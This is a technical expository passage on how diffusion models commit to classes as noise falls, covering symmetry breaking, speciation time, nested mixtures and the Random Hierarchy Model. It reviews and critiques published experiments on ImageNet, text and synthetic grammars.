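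Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) introduced this account in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*. In physics, *spontaneous symmetry breaking* occurs when a system ends up in one of several outcomes even though its laws treat them all alike. Ambrogioni (2023) points out in *The statistical thermodynamics of generative diffusion models* that the equation above also describes a simple magnet, which has no preferred direction when hot and acquires one as it cools. In both systems, sensitivity to a small push grows without limit near the critical point. Here the central resting point moves by the size of the push multiplied by $1/(s^2-1)$, a factor of one third at $s = 2$ and nearly five at $s = 1.1$.

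The peaks appear abruptly, but samples commit to a side more slowly. The table gives the probability that two continuations from the same noisy value end on the same side. With an ideal denoiser, a forward-backward experiment preserves the original side with the same probability, because the original is also a random draw from the clean values compatible with the noisy one.

| Noise $s$ | Peaks of the density | Two continuations agree |
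|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 53% |
| 2 | 0 | 60% |
| 1 | 0, about to split | 78% |
| 0.8 | ±0.88 | 85% |
| 0.5 | ±0.999 | 97% |
| 0.25 | ±1.000 | over 99.9% |

Agreement is already well above chance when the centre becomes unstable. Raya and Ambrogioni therefore overstate the case here when they say the choice depends "almost exclusively" on fluctuations around the critical time, unless "around" covers a wide range of times.

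*Generative diffusion in long-range correlated landscapes* (2026) separates two definitions of the critical time, one based on when a sample commits to a category and the other on the shape of the density. The second has two versions, because new peaks can appear while the central one is still stable. The critical time also depends on how the forward process scales the image. In Raya and Ambrogioni's version of the two-point example, the image shrinks as the noise grows. Undoing this shrinkage during generation pushes every value outwards, so the centre becomes unstable slightly earlier, at an SNR of 0.71 instead of 1.

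### From one number to an image

Now suppose that an image has $d$ colour values and belongs to one of two equally common classes. The classes are Gaussian clouds centred on $+m$ and $-m$, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. Only the position along the line between the centres separates the classes, so the problem reduces to the two-point example, with variation inside each class acting as extra noise. The density has two peaks when

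$$|m|^2 > s^2 + \sigma^2.$$

If the two classes differ by 1 in every colour value, then $|m| = \sqrt{d}$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so $|m|$ is about 55, and the classes stay distinct until the noise on each value is about 55 times the class difference in that value.

Scaling up the table puts the transition at noise levels between roughly $4|m|$ and $|m|/4$, whatever the dimension $d$. This sixteenfold range takes up a shrinking share of the whole process as $d$ grows, because the number of times the noise must halve between the transition and a nearly clean image grows with the logarithm of $d$. The transition becomes a sharp jump only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions.

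Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, call this transition *speciation* and give a rule for locating it in real data. In their forward process, the image shrinks by $e^{-t}$ and the noise variance is $1 - e^{-2t}$. Let $\Lambda$ be the largest eigenvalue of the data covariance, or the variance along the most variable direction. The speciation time is

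$$t_S = \tfrac{1}{2}\log \Lambda.$$

At this time, the variance left along that direction, $\Lambda e^{-2t}$, has fallen to 1, close to the variance of the noise. If most of that variance comes from the gap between two classes, noise begins to hide the gap at this point.

Biroli and colleagues tested the rule on five image sets with two classes each, such as pandas and seashores for ImageNet. They trained a U-Net denoiser on each set, generated two continuations from the same noisy latent, and used a classifier to check whether both belonged to the same class. The SNR column follows from their formula.

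| Image set | Colour values per image | $\Lambda$ | Predicted $t_S$ | SNR at $t_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,024 | 7.66 | 1.02 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16.72 | 1.41 | 0.064 |
| ImageNet, 16 pixels wide | 768 | 3.05 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| ImageNet, 32 pixels wide | 3,072 | 12.11 | 1.25 | 0.090 |
| LSUN | 12,288 | 60.52 | 2.05 | 0.017 |

In every set, agreement rose from 50% at times well above the predicted $t_S$ to nearly 100% at times well below it. When each time axis is divided by its predicted $t_S$, the five curves look much alike. The comparison uses these curves rather than a measured time for each set, so it confirms the scaling and the approximate values of $t_S$, but not their second decimal place.

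The rule gives only approximate times. Biroli and colleagues note that the threshold of 1 is a convention, and that another number of similar size would also work for large $\Lambda$. A threshold of 2 would lower every predicted time by 0.35, which is a 17% reduction for LSUN but more than 60% for the smaller ImageNet images.

The two ImageNet sets also support the earlier rule for image size, which implies that doubling the width should quadruple $\Lambda$. $\Lambda$ grew by a factor of 3.97.

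Raya and Ambrogioni looked for a transition in trained models by skipping the early denoising steps and starting generation from pure noise at progressively lower noise levels. On MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and CelebA, FID stayed roughly constant up to a threshold and then worsened sharply. Starting late from a Gaussian fitted to the noisy training data also made short runs much better. With ten stochastic steps on CelebA faces 64 pixels wide, it lowered FID from 36.66 to 23.79.

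These results show that a Gaussian describes the noisy data well until fairly late, so a fitted Gaussian can replace most of what the early steps do. They don't show that a category emerges at the threshold. If the clean data were Gaussian, sampling could start from a fitted Gaussian at any noise level, even though there would be no transition.

In a second, more direct measurement, Raya and Ambrogioni used the network's output to reconstruct a potential, a landscape whose valleys attract samples, along curves between pairs of generated images. The potential changed from one valley to two, but at a clearly lower noise level than the late-start threshold. They suggest that large groups of images separate first and individual images later. *The Information Dynamics of Generative Diffusion* (2025) likewise describes generation as a sequence of symmetry-breaking transitions.

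This theory assumes an ideal denoiser. *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?* (2026) reports that, on CIFAR-10, a trained model commits to a class as predicted from the data, except that it produces some classes too often. *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same criterion for speciation in models that corrupt discrete symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise.

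### Groups within groups

Most collections have more than two categories, and some categories contain others. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, treat the data as a mixture of many components. Take a small group of components, such as brown cats, and a larger group that contains it, such as all cats. Add noise to a random brown cat, then denoise it with a sampler for the whole collection. Their theorem bounds an interval of noise levels at which the result is close to a random cat of any colour:

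- At the lower end, there is enough noise to make brown cats almost indistinguishable from cats in general.
- At the upper end, there is still little enough noise to tell every component of the cat group from every component outside it.

The proof assumes an exact denoiser and continuous time. Each component must be strongly log-concave, meaning it has a single peak and falls off at least as fast as some Gaussian. The densities must also be smooth, with bounded moments. A category such as "cat" can consist of many components, so it may have many peaks.

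The interval of noise levels can be empty. For Gaussian components of equal width, its ends depend mainly on the distances between components. The noise must be well above the largest distance between the small group and any member of the larger one, and well below the smallest distance from the larger group to everything else. A category therefore has its own interval only if its members are much closer to one another than to the rest of the data.

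One of Li and Chen's examples has four clusters of unit variance, at −15,100, −14,900, 14,900 and 15,100. With their error setting of 0.1, the formulas guarantee the following for a sample from the cluster at −14,900.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Where the denoised sample lands |
|---|---|
| up to 13 | the same cluster |
| 2,000 to 3,750 | either cluster on the left |
| above 300,000 | any of the four |

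The information about which cluster the sample came from is lost somewhere between the first two rows, and the information about which side it came from is lost between the last two. The guarantees are conservative. Scaling up the two-point table puts the loss of the cluster between about 25 and 400, and the loss of the side between about 3,750 and 60,000.

Li and Chen extend this to a tree of nested Gaussian groups in which distances shrink steeply from one level to the next. They prove that there is an increasing sequence of noise levels such that noising a sample to each level and then denoising it returns a random member of a successively larger group. Generation passes through these noise levels in reverse, narrowing the choice from large groups to small ones. Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, instead derives a transition for tree-structured data in which larger features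 are made of smaller ones.

The tree in Li and Chen's proof is a hierarchy of distances, which need not match a hierarchy of concepts. If a dog on snow is closer in pixel space to a cat on snow than to a dog on grass, the background separates before the animal. Li, Karan and Chen (2025), in *Blink of an eye*, prove a more general theorem that drops the assumptions about the shape of the components and gives a bound independent of the number of dimensions. It covers any process that gradually destroys information in a Markov chain, including language models that generate text one token at a time. They find that a generative model's hierarchy can resemble the one that produced the data if both come from the same kind of sampler, but that in general the two may differ. Photographs do not come from a denoising process, so a match is not guaranteed.

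Li and Chen also tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 250 generated pictures of cars, with 500 noise levels. They used CLIP to label each picture's background, the size of the car and the intensity of its colour. The share of pictures that kept their background fell by 25% between levels 480 and 490, and the share that kept the car's size fell by 15% between levels 470 and 490. Colour intensity changed much less sharply and at lower noise, mostly between levels 450 and 470. In pictures of laboratory technicians, with 100 noise levels, agreement on gender dropped from over 80% to roughly 50% between levels 80 and 84.

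The gender result comes closest to showing a sudden loss of a category. The car labels are harder to interpret because the original prompt asked for an empty street and a brightly coloured car, which left little variation in two of the three attributes. Size and colour intensity are also continuous, and sorting them into three labels can make a gradual change look sudden.

### An attribute that only sharpens

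Suppose the average brightness of each image in a collection follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and we add noise with standard deviation $s$. The noisy brightness $x$ also follows a bell curve at every noise level, so its density never splits into separate peaks. The ideal estimate of the original brightness, $x/(1+s^2)$, is always closer to the mean than $x$ is, so the centre never becomes unstable. As the noise falls, the range of plausible values only narrows, as it did for the Gaussian features considered earlier.

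Labelling images as lighter or darker than average can still make brightness look like a category. The table compares this label with the side in the two-point example, again by the probability that two continuations agree.

| Noise $s$ | Side, +1 or −1 | Lighter or darker than average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% | 56% |
| 1 | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 97% | 80% |
| 0.25 | over 99.9% | 89% |

Both curves rise, so a rising curve is weak evidence of a category. They differ most at low noise. Halving the noise roughly halves the remaining disagreement about the brightness label, because some images are always close to the dividing line. With two separated values, disagreement disappears much faster. Learning which of the two values an image has gives at most one bit in total, while at low noise every halving adds another bit about the exact brightness.

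The covariance rule of Biroli and colleagues assigns these two cases the same speciation time because both have a variance of 1. In the model with two Gaussian classes, the variance along the line between the centres is $|m|^2 + \sigma^2$, but the peaks merge when the noise variance reaches $|m|^2 - \sigma^2$. Variation within the classes therefore raises the noise level at which the rule predicts a transition but lowers the level at which the peaks merge. The rule works when the largest source of variation is a gap between classes, as in the pairs of classes that Biroli and colleagues chose, but in a varied collection of photographs the largest source could be lighting.

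Later theory replaces variance with the evidence for each class. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), Achilli and colleagues place the merging of two classes at the point where the average evidence separating them is about as large as its random fluctuations. This criterion also covers classes that have the same average image but differ in how their parts vary together, and it predicts successive times for nested classes. *The Entropic Signature of Class Speciation in Diffusion Models* (2026) adds that a class must remain identifiable after a small amount of noise is added. This requirement is meant to rule out arbitrary partitions, such as a line through a smooth range of brightness. *Measuring Semantic Information Production in Generative Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes finding these transitions in trained models by tracking how quickly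 uncertainty about the class falls, without assuming any particular distribution.

Whether an attribute is discrete depends on the collection of images. If the photographs come only from midday and midnight, the distribution of brightness has two separate peaks. A sample can then commit to day or night within a limited range of noise levels, while its exact brightness within that group keeps getting more precise. The same can happen with the presence of an object or the choice between two species, if few images lie in between.

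Li and Chen say that their theorems do not cover features that vary continuously, as colour, height and orientation usually do. In their example, an orange car should turn red or yellow after less noising than it takes to turn purple. They also believe that natural data have more continuous features than discrete ones. The theory therefore covers the choice between well-separated groups, but not most of the variation within a group.

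## Noise levels and tree-structured data

The mixture theories treat a category as a cloud of points. They can predict when a sample loses its category, but not what happens to the parts of a picture when its category changes, because they don't represent parts such as ears or paws. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, studied these changes in photographs, and then in an artificial language whose categories are made of parts, which are made of smaller parts.

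### Photographs that change class

They used a diffusion model that was trained on ImageNet without class labels and generates images 256 pixels wide in 1,000 steps. They ran the forward-backward experiment on 10,000 photographs, ten from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at noise levels across the whole schedule. Because the model receives no label or prompt, its only information about the original image's class comes from the noisy latent.

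Sclocchi and colleagues compared each new image with its original by passing both through ConvNeXt Base, an image classifier that ranks the correct class among its top five for 96.9% of ImageNet images. Its layers range from edge detectors to object detectors, and the last one outputs the *logits*, one score per class. At every layer, they standardised the activations and computed the cosine similarity between those of the two images, which is 1 when the activations match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

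At low noise, the early layers change first and the logits hardly change. Near the middle of the schedule, at about $t = 500$, the similarity of the logits drops sharply, while that of the early layers keeps falling smoothly. Just past the drop, the early layers are the most similar of all the layers. Three classifiers from the older ResNet family showed the same pattern. If the diffusion model follows the common linear schedule, the drop comes at an SNR of about 0.085, well inside the range where Choi and colleagues found that recognisable content disappears.

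The pictures suggest that the early layers may be picking up details such as parts, shapes and colours, which remain when the object changes. A dog becomes a jaguar with the dog's ears and paws, a car becomes a sofa whose armrests have the shape of the headlights, and a leopard becomes a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

The drop may look more sudden than it is, because each plotted similarity is the most common value among the 10,000 images, not the average. Some images presumably lose their class at lower noise than others, so at intermediate levels the logit similarities may form a high group and a low group. The most common value would then jump from the high group to the low one as soon as the low one had the taller peak, even if the share of images that keep their class fell gradually. The curve still shows that the change happens near the middle of the schedule.

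### The dispute with Ho and colleagues

Ho and colleagues generated faces from shared noisy latents at noise levels 1,000, 750, 500 and 250 of 1,000. They concluded that light noise preserves everything except fine details, and that under heavy noise "only large scale features are preserved". Sclocchi and colleagues agree about light noise but disagree about heavy noise. In their experiment, low-level features can remain after the class is lost.

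The disagreement is partly about terminology. *Scale* means size in pixels, while *level* means position in a hierarchy of parts. A broad orange background is large in scale but low in level, since a network needs very little processing to detect it. Ho and colleagues also worked with faces, which all belong to the same class, so their images could not show whether a small feature persists when the class changes.

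Both claims could be true of the same photographs. Early classifier layers respond to colour and brightness as well as to small edges, and broad areas of colour should survive noise the longest, given the power spectrum. If those areas produce the remaining similarity in the early layers, then large-scale features survive, as Ho and colleagues held, even though the class is lost. The inherited ears and armrests are harder to explain this way, but they are a handful of illustrated cases, and two animals facing the camera will have ears in similar places anyway. A more direct test would remove the low spatial frequencies from both pictures before passing them to the classifier. If the early layers still matched at high noise, the surviving features would have to be small.

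### Whether the crossing needs a hierarchy

Sclocchi and colleagues argue that a Gaussian mixture cannot reproduce their result, and they ran a control to test this. Their data had 1,024 dimensions and two classes, centred on +1 and −1 in every coordinate, with a variance of 1 around each centre. They trained a network with six hidden layers, which classified the test data perfectly, and repeated the forward-backward experiment with the exact denoiser. The similarity of the logits and that of the hidden layers dropped together at about 0.6 of the schedule, and no curves crossed.

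This rules out the worry that any classifier would produce a crossing on any data. However, the class is the only structure in the control's mixture, and a mixture with features of several sizes behaves differently. Suppose one coordinate is +1 or −1 and gives the class, a broad brightness feature has variance 100, and many fine details have variance 0.01 each, all independent. Suppose also that half the units in an early layer respond to the brightness and half to the details. For a Gaussian feature of variance $V$ and noise of standard deviation $s$, the correlation between the original value and the new one is $V/(V+s^2)$. For the class, the table gives the same kind of correlation, which is the share of runs that keep the class minus the share that switch.

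| Noise $s$ | Class similarity | Early-layer similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | over 0.99 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.43 |

The curves cross shortly after $s = 1$ even though nothing in these data is a part of anything else, so Sclocchi and colleagues' claim that the crossing is unique to compositional data is too strong. In photographs, the crossing shows that some features change before the class does and others persist after it changes, but not that these features are the parts that make up the class.

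The classifier adds its own uncertainties. A cosine of 0.5 does not represent the same amount of preserved information in the first layer as in the logits, so the exact noise level where two curves meet has no special meaning. The shapes of the curves are more informative. A classifier also learns whatever helps it distinguish its labels, so its layers may not match the objects, parts and edges a person would identify. Data with an exactly known hierarchy makes it easier to find out what a hierarchy would predict.

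### The Random Hierarchy Model

Cagnetta and colleagues had designed such data to study how deep networks learn. In their *Random Hierarchy Model*, a datum is a string of symbols that grows from a single class symbol, as a sentence grows from the rules of a grammar. Four numbers define it:

- $v$ is the number of different symbols at each level, including the number of classes at the top.
- $m$ is the number of rules for each symbol. A rule replaces a symbol with a group of symbols one level down, and generation picks one of the $m$ rules at random each time.
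- $s$ is the number of symbols in each group.
- $L$ is the number of times the replacement happens, so the final string has $s^L$ symbols.

In a picture, the class "snow leopard" might expand into a head and paws, and the head into eyes, ears and a mouth. The $m$ rules are then different ways for a head to look. The model draws its rules at random before generating any data and keeps them fixed. Two different parents never produce the same group of symbols, so a clean string determines its whole tree, including the class.

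The rules allow only some groups. There are $vm$ rules at each level and $v^s$ possible groups, so the allowed fraction is

$$f = \frac{vm}{v^s} = \frac{m}{v^{s-1}}.$$

Sclocchi and colleagues mostly use $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, which makes 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs legal ($f = 0.25$). With $L = 10$, a string has 1,024 symbols. Each class contains about $10^{924}$ legal strings, but only about one in $10^{616}$ of all possible strings is legal.

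All visible symbols have the same size and contrast, and the same noise acts on all of them. Each class contains so many different strings that the average strings of different classes are almost identical, so the classes lack the single high-variance direction between them that the speciation rule uses. The class depends on which symbols occur together, which is the kind of information that an image's power spectrum leaves out.

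### Exact denoising with belief propagation

Denoising these strings doesn't require a neural network because the rules are known. Each visible symbol becomes a list of $v$ numbers, with a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 elsewhere, and Gaussian noise is added to the list. Bayes' rule converts the noisy list into a probability for each of the $v$ symbols, just as it gave $\tanh(a_t x_t/s_t^2)$ for the black-or-white pixel. These probabilities ignore the neighbouring symbols, so an algorithm called *belief propagation* then incorporates information from the rest of the tree in two passes.

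The upward pass starts from the visible symbols. For each possible parent $y$, it goes through the rules for $y$, multiplies the probabilities of the children that each rule requires, and adds up the products:

$$\nu(y) \propto \sum_{y \to (x_1, \dots, x_s)} \nu(x_1)\cdots\nu(x_s).$$

Repeating this level by level gives the probability of each class. The downward pass starts at the top and computes the evidence about each symbol from its parent and siblings. Multiplying the upward and downward results for each possible value of a symbol, then rescaling the products to add up to 1, gives the exact probability of each value given the entire noisy string.

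Context can narrow the candidates for a symbol that noise has erased. If the left symbol of a pair is erased and the right one is still clear, about 9 of the 32 candidates for the left symbol make a legal pair with the right one. If the parent is also known, an average of about 1.2 candidates remain.

The same probabilities can be used to generate a string by drawing a class, then one of that class's rules, and so on down the tree, updating the probabilities after each draw. This gives an exact sample from $p(x_0|x_t)$, so the forward-backward experiment has an ideal denoiser here, and any transition it shows is a property of the data.

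Sclocchi and colleagues also used this setting to check their use of classifier layers. They trained a seven-layer convolutional network on a seven-level grammar and used it in the forward-backward experiment. The curves for the network's layers crossed in the same way as the curves for the true levels of the tree. This is good evidence for the method, but the network had exactly one layer per level of the grammar, and ConvNeXt does not have that advantage with photographs.

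### Why the class disappears suddenly

A simpler form of noise makes the transition possible to calculate. A corruption $\epsilon$ gives the correct visible symbol a probability of $1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/v$ and every other symbol a probability of $\epsilon/v$, so $\epsilon = 0$ is a clean string and $\epsilon = 1$ is pure noise. Let $p$ be the probability of the correct symbol at one level, and $p'$ the same probability one level higher after the upward pass. Averaged over the random choice of rules, they are related by

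$$p' = \frac{p^s + c\,w}{p^s + w}, \qquad w = f\,(1-p^s), \qquad c = \frac{m-1}{mv-1}.$$

The whole group of children is correct with probability $p^s$, which counts towards the true parent. Wrong groups have the remaining probability, $1-p^s$. Only a fraction $f$ of them are legal, so the legal ones have a combined weight of $w = f(1-p^s)$. Of the $mv-1$ wrong legal groups, $m-1$ are other ways of writing the true parent, so a share $c = (m-1)/(mv-1)$ of $w$ also counts towards it. The formula excludes illegal groups and divides the true parent's weight by the total weight of the legal groups, $p^s + w$.

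With $v = 32$, $m = 8$ and $s = 2$, a starting probability of 0.5 rises to 0.58 one level up, then to 0.68 and 0.78, and passes 0.99 by the eighth level. A starting probability of 0.2 falls to 0.17, then 0.13 and 0.09, and ends near the chance level of 1/32. The values 1/32, about 0.293, and 1 stay the same from level to level. The middle value is unstable, so probabilities that start above it rise towards 1 and those that start below it fall towards 1/32. Since $p = 1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/v$ for the visible symbols, this dividing value corresponds to a corruption $\epsilon$ of about 0.73. Belief propagation on actual strings gives a transition at about 0.74. Each additional level applies the formula once more and moves probabilities on either side of the dividing value further apart. With infinitely many levels, the probability of recovering the class becomes a step function of $\epsilon$.

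The transition exists only when $sf$ is below 1 (apart from a small correction for finite $v$), so the language must be redundant, meaning that most combinations of parts never occur. Suppose each child is wrong with a small probability $\delta$. A group of $s$ children then contains an error with probability about $s\delta$. A fraction $f$ of these errors produce another legal group, and belief propagation can repair the rest, so the parent is wrong with probability about $sf\delta$. In the grammar above, $sf = 0.5$, so the error probability halves at each level on the way up. With $m = 24$ instead of 8, $sf$ would be 1.5 and the error probability would grow by about half at each level, so even the slightest noise would destroy the class in a deep enough tree.

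Recovering a visible symbol differs from recovering the class because the algorithm starts with a direct but noisy reading of that symbol. The next table shows the probability that a forward-backward experiment leaves the class, or a given visible symbol, unchanged in a ten-level tree, calculated from the averaged equations for both passes. A random guess would be right 3% of the time in either case.

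| Corruption $\epsilon$ | Class unchanged | Visible symbol unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 0.7 | 92% | 89% |
| 0.8 | 3% | 44% |
| 0.9 | 3% | 19% |

The values in these two columns cross, as the ImageNet curves do. Below the transition, the class is more likely to be preserved than a visible symbol, because errors in individual symbols rarely propagate to the top of the tree. Above it, the class is random, but almost half of the visible symbols are still unchanged at $\epsilon = 0.8$.

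The table shows that generation in this grammar settles some details before the subject and others after it, which complicates the idea that a diffusion model settles the subject first. At $\epsilon = 0.8$, a sampler has no information about the class, yet 44% of the visible symbols already agree with the final string. As the noise decreases, the class settles over a short range of noise levels, and the remaining symbols continue to change below that range.

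### Changes in blocks

The grammar also predicts which symbols change together. Changing a symbol high in the tree rewrites everything below it, so a whole block of the string changes at once. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues calculated how large these blocks should be and looked for them in text and photographs (*Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, 2024).

For each position $i$ in the string, let $\sigma_i$ be +1 if a forward-backward run changes the symbol and −1 if it does not. Repeating the run many times from the same string shows whether changes at two positions tend to coincide:

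$$C_{ij} = \langle\sigma_i\sigma_j\rangle - \langle\sigma_i\rangle\langle\sigma_j\rangle.$$

The angle brackets are averages over runs, and $C_{ij}$ is then averaged over starting strings. The *dynamical susceptibility*, a quantity from the physics of glasses and liquids, adds up all these covariances and divides by the part that each position contributes alone:

$$\chi = \frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j} C_{ij}}{\sum_i C_{ii}}.$$

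If all positions change independently, $\chi = 1$. If the string consists of blocks of eight symbols that always change together, $\chi = 8$.

At low noise, only symbols near the bottom of the tree change, and the blocks are small. As the noise approaches the transition, higher symbols also change and the blocks grow. Beyond the transition, the highest symbols change in nearly every run. Only lower symbols still change in some runs and survive in others, so the blocks shrink again. The susceptibility should therefore peak at the class transition.

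Near the recursion's unstable value of 0.293, each level multiplies the distance from that value by about 1.44. Corruption closer to the transition therefore takes more levels to produce a clear outcome, and each extra level doubles the size of a block. Halving the distance to the transition makes the blocks three to four times as long, and in an infinitely deep tree their length grows without limit as the corruption approaches the transition.

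Simulations with 256 starting strings of 512 symbols, each run 256 times, agreed with this. The susceptibility peaked at a corruption of about 0.74. It also peaked in *masked diffusion*, the usual method for text, in which noise replaces symbols with a blank instead of blurring them. That peak came when about 30% of the symbols were blank. The two numbers measure different things, because the $\epsilon$ process leaves partial evidence at every position, while masking leaves full evidence at some positions and none at others.

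The experiment on real text used 300 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) It masked part of each passage, had a masked diffusion language model fill the gaps, and repeated this 50 times at each masking fraction. One passage describes American soldiers under siege in Korea. With 30% of it masked, the new version still describes the siege but has ten infantry attacks instead of twenty. With 90% masked, the new version describes an archaeological dig. The distance over which changes were correlated grew with the masking fraction, peaked at seven or eight tokens when the fraction was about 0.6, and then shrank. The susceptibility peaked at the same fraction.

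The experiment on photographs used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet, with 344 starting images and 128 runs for each. It divided each image into a grid of 7 by 7 patches and described each patch by its final-layer activations in CLIP's image encoder. The size of the change in those activations replaced $\sigma_i$. The susceptibility peaked between 0.6 and 0.7 of the schedule, where the paper also places the class transition. In the ConvNeXt experiment, the transition was near 0.5, but that experiment used a different diffusion model, possibly with a different schedule.

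To test whether ordinary spatial correlation could explain the results, they repeated the calculation for a *Gaussian random field*, a random pattern with a power-law spectrum like that of photographs but no underlying tree structure. Noise hides the fine waves of such a pattern before the broad ones, so the size of the changed regions grows steadily with the noise, without peaking at an intermediate level. The spectrum alone is therefore unlikely to account for the results on text and photographs. The paper describes the spectral and hierarchical accounts as complementary, with the first dealing with geometry in pixels and the second with parts of objects.

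A peak can, however, arise without a hierarchy of parts. Suppose an image has 49 patches and belongs to one of 1,000 equally common classes, with no levels in between. Each patch changes, independently of the others, in 30% of the runs that keep the class and 90% of the runs that lose it. At low noise, every run keeps the class and $\chi$ is 1. When half the runs lose the class, $\chi$ rises to 19, because a change in one patch makes it more likely that the class has changed, and most of the other patches with it. At very high noise, 99.9% of runs lose the class and $\chi$ falls back to 1.2. Susceptibility grows in this example without any spatial structure, whereas Favero's thesis holds that Gaussian mixtures lack a growing susceptibility because they have no spatial structure.

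Every pair of patches in the flat example is equally correlated, regardless of distance. In the grammar, neighbouring symbols are more strongly correlated than distant ones, and correlations extend over longer distances closer to the transition. The text results show this pattern, which makes them better evidence for a hierarchy than the peak alone. The photographs provide weaker evidence of this pattern because a 7 by 7 grid of patches allows only a short range of distances. CLIP's encoder also computes each patch's description using information from all the others, so some of the correlation may come from the encoder.

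### From the grammar to photographs

Belief propagation is given every rule, whereas a diffusion model has to learn the structure of its data from examples. However, Sclocchi and colleagues point to later work by Mei, who showed that U-Nets can efficiently approximate belief propagation on data of this kind. A U-Net's skip connections carry information from its shrinking half to its expanding half, much as the downward pass of belief propagation reuses results from the upward pass. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) compares trained networks with belief propagation, including versions that resolve only part of the hierarchy, which shows which levels a network has learned.

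The order in which networks learn patterns provides separate evidence for the grammar. Favero argues that a network trained on hierarchical data should learn local rules before long-range structure, while one trained on data described only by a power spectrum should learn broad, high-variance patterns first. He reports that text and image diffusion models follow the local-to-global order, and that models trained on too little data produce output that is coherent only locally. Such a model might have no proper class transition, because it has learned the parts without the rules for combining them.

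Kang, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Data with Chains of Forward-Backward Diffusion Steps*, repeatedly feed the result of one forward-backward run into the next and measure how fast each level loses information about the starting point. In the grammar, with the smallest possible step (one symbol masked at a time), they predict that the highest levels change most slowly when $sf$ is below 1 and fastest when it is above 1. In strict grammars, the legal strings also split into islands, so that no number of single-symbol changes can reach most of the other legal strings. For pairs in a very deep tree, their formula predicts that this happens when $f$ is below about 0.40. The grammar with $f = 0.25$ is below this threshold, so repeatedly adding small amounts of noise does not have the same effect as adding a large amount once. With larger steps the chain can move between the islands,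 and with large enough steps the order of the levels from slowest to fastest reverses.

Their test on text used 256 passages and a masked diffusion model called LLaDA, with the layers of a separate language model, Mistral 7B, standing in for the levels. With small steps, the text changed slowly, and among the early and middle layers, the deeper ones retained information about the original for longer. With large steps, the deeper layers changed faster than the early ones. The same reversal occurred in images. This extends the crossing from the ImageNet experiment to language, although the work comes from the same research group and also uses a network's layers to represent the levels. The chains had to be short because the model's errors accumulate, and the text turns to nonsense after about 300 masked tokens in total.

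Photographs differ from the grammar in several ways that could change its predictions. Favero lists the grammar's fixed, regular tree, its random rules, and its lack of ambiguity and context. In the grammar, a group of symbols has only one possible parent, but a patch of brown fur in a photograph may belong to a dog, a bear or a rug, and only the surroundings show which. Objects in photographs also hide one another and vary continuously in pose and lighting, and the grammar's strings of discrete symbols have no equivalent of this.

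The random rules matter most for the meaning of "class", because they make every class about equally different from every other. A string that loses its class can therefore end up in any of them. In ImageNet, by contrast, more than a hundred classes are breeds of dog, which share most of their parts. Denoising an image of a spaniel may well produce a terrier at noise levels too low to produce a sofa, so the grammar's single transition could correspond to several in photographs.

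## Whether noise levels correspond to levels of concepts

In the grammar of the previous section, the levels were part of the design. Some researchers claim that photographs have levels too, and that noise exposes them one at a time, so that a denoiser works with "dog" at high noise and with "eyes" or "collar" further down. The argument has three steps:

1. Images come from a hierarchy of concepts, in which high-level concepts influence which low-level ones appear together.
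2. Noise removes the low-level concepts first.
3. A denoiser at noise level $t$ therefore has to work from the concepts that remain, and its internal representation recovers that level of the hierarchy.

Kong, Chen and colleagues (2024) develop this argument in detail in *Learning Discrete Concepts in Latent Hierarchical Models*. Their theorems concern the first step, and they offer the other two steps as an interpretation. (A different Kong and colleagues wrote *Information-Theoretic Diffusion*.)

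### Recovering concepts from images alone

Many different sets of hidden concepts could produce the same collection of images. A hierarchy is *identifiable* if the images rule out all the alternatives, apart from trivial differences such as the names of the concepts. In the model of Kong and colleagues, an image is

$$x = g(d, c),$$

where $d$ is a list of discrete concepts that affect the pixels directly, such as types of ear or eye, and $c$ is a list of continuous quantities such as size, lighting and angle. Higher concepts affect the image only through $d$. A dog's breed, for example, would explain why certain eyes and certain fur go together.

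The first theorem gives conditions under which $d$ can be recovered. It assumes that the image determines every discrete concept and every continuous quantity, and that it varies continuously with the continuous quantities. The images for each combination of discrete concepts then form a connected set, and no two of these sets meet, so the data are enough to identify which combination an image has. Separating a combination into individual concepts mainly requires that every combination has a nonzero probability and that the set of pixels one concept affects is never contained in the set another affects. Each concept and the pixels it affects can then be recovered, up to renaming.

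The second theorem shows that higher concepts can be identified from how the lower ones vary together. Suppose eyes and ears each come in three shapes and are related only through breed, which has two values. Within each breed, eye shape and ear shape are independent, so the 3 × 3 table of their joint probabilities is a mixture of two tables, one per breed, each the product of an eye distribution and an ear distribution. The smallest number of product tables that can be mixed to give the joint table is its *non-negative rank*. A rank of 2 reveals a hidden variable with two values, even though no image is labeled by breed.

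Repeating this test on different groups of concepts recovers the graph of the hierarchy under three main conditions:

- Each hidden concept has enough children and neighbours of its own.
- No hidden concept belongs to a triangle of directly linked concepts.
- Every independence in the data reflects the graph and not a coincidence.

(A fourth condition covers concepts with two causes.)

Even then, the theorem recovers the graph only up to certain merges and reversals of arrows. In a tree where no concept has two parents, Bayes' rule can reverse the arrow between two hidden concepts without changing the distribution of the data, just as it reversed the encoder of a diffusion model. The data therefore don't determine which hidden concept is at the top.

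The conditions are also hard for photographs to meet. For example, an image does not determine the shape of an ear hidden behind a tree. The requirement that every combination can occur excludes even the Random Hierarchy Model, because its sudden class transition depends on most combinations of parts never occurring.

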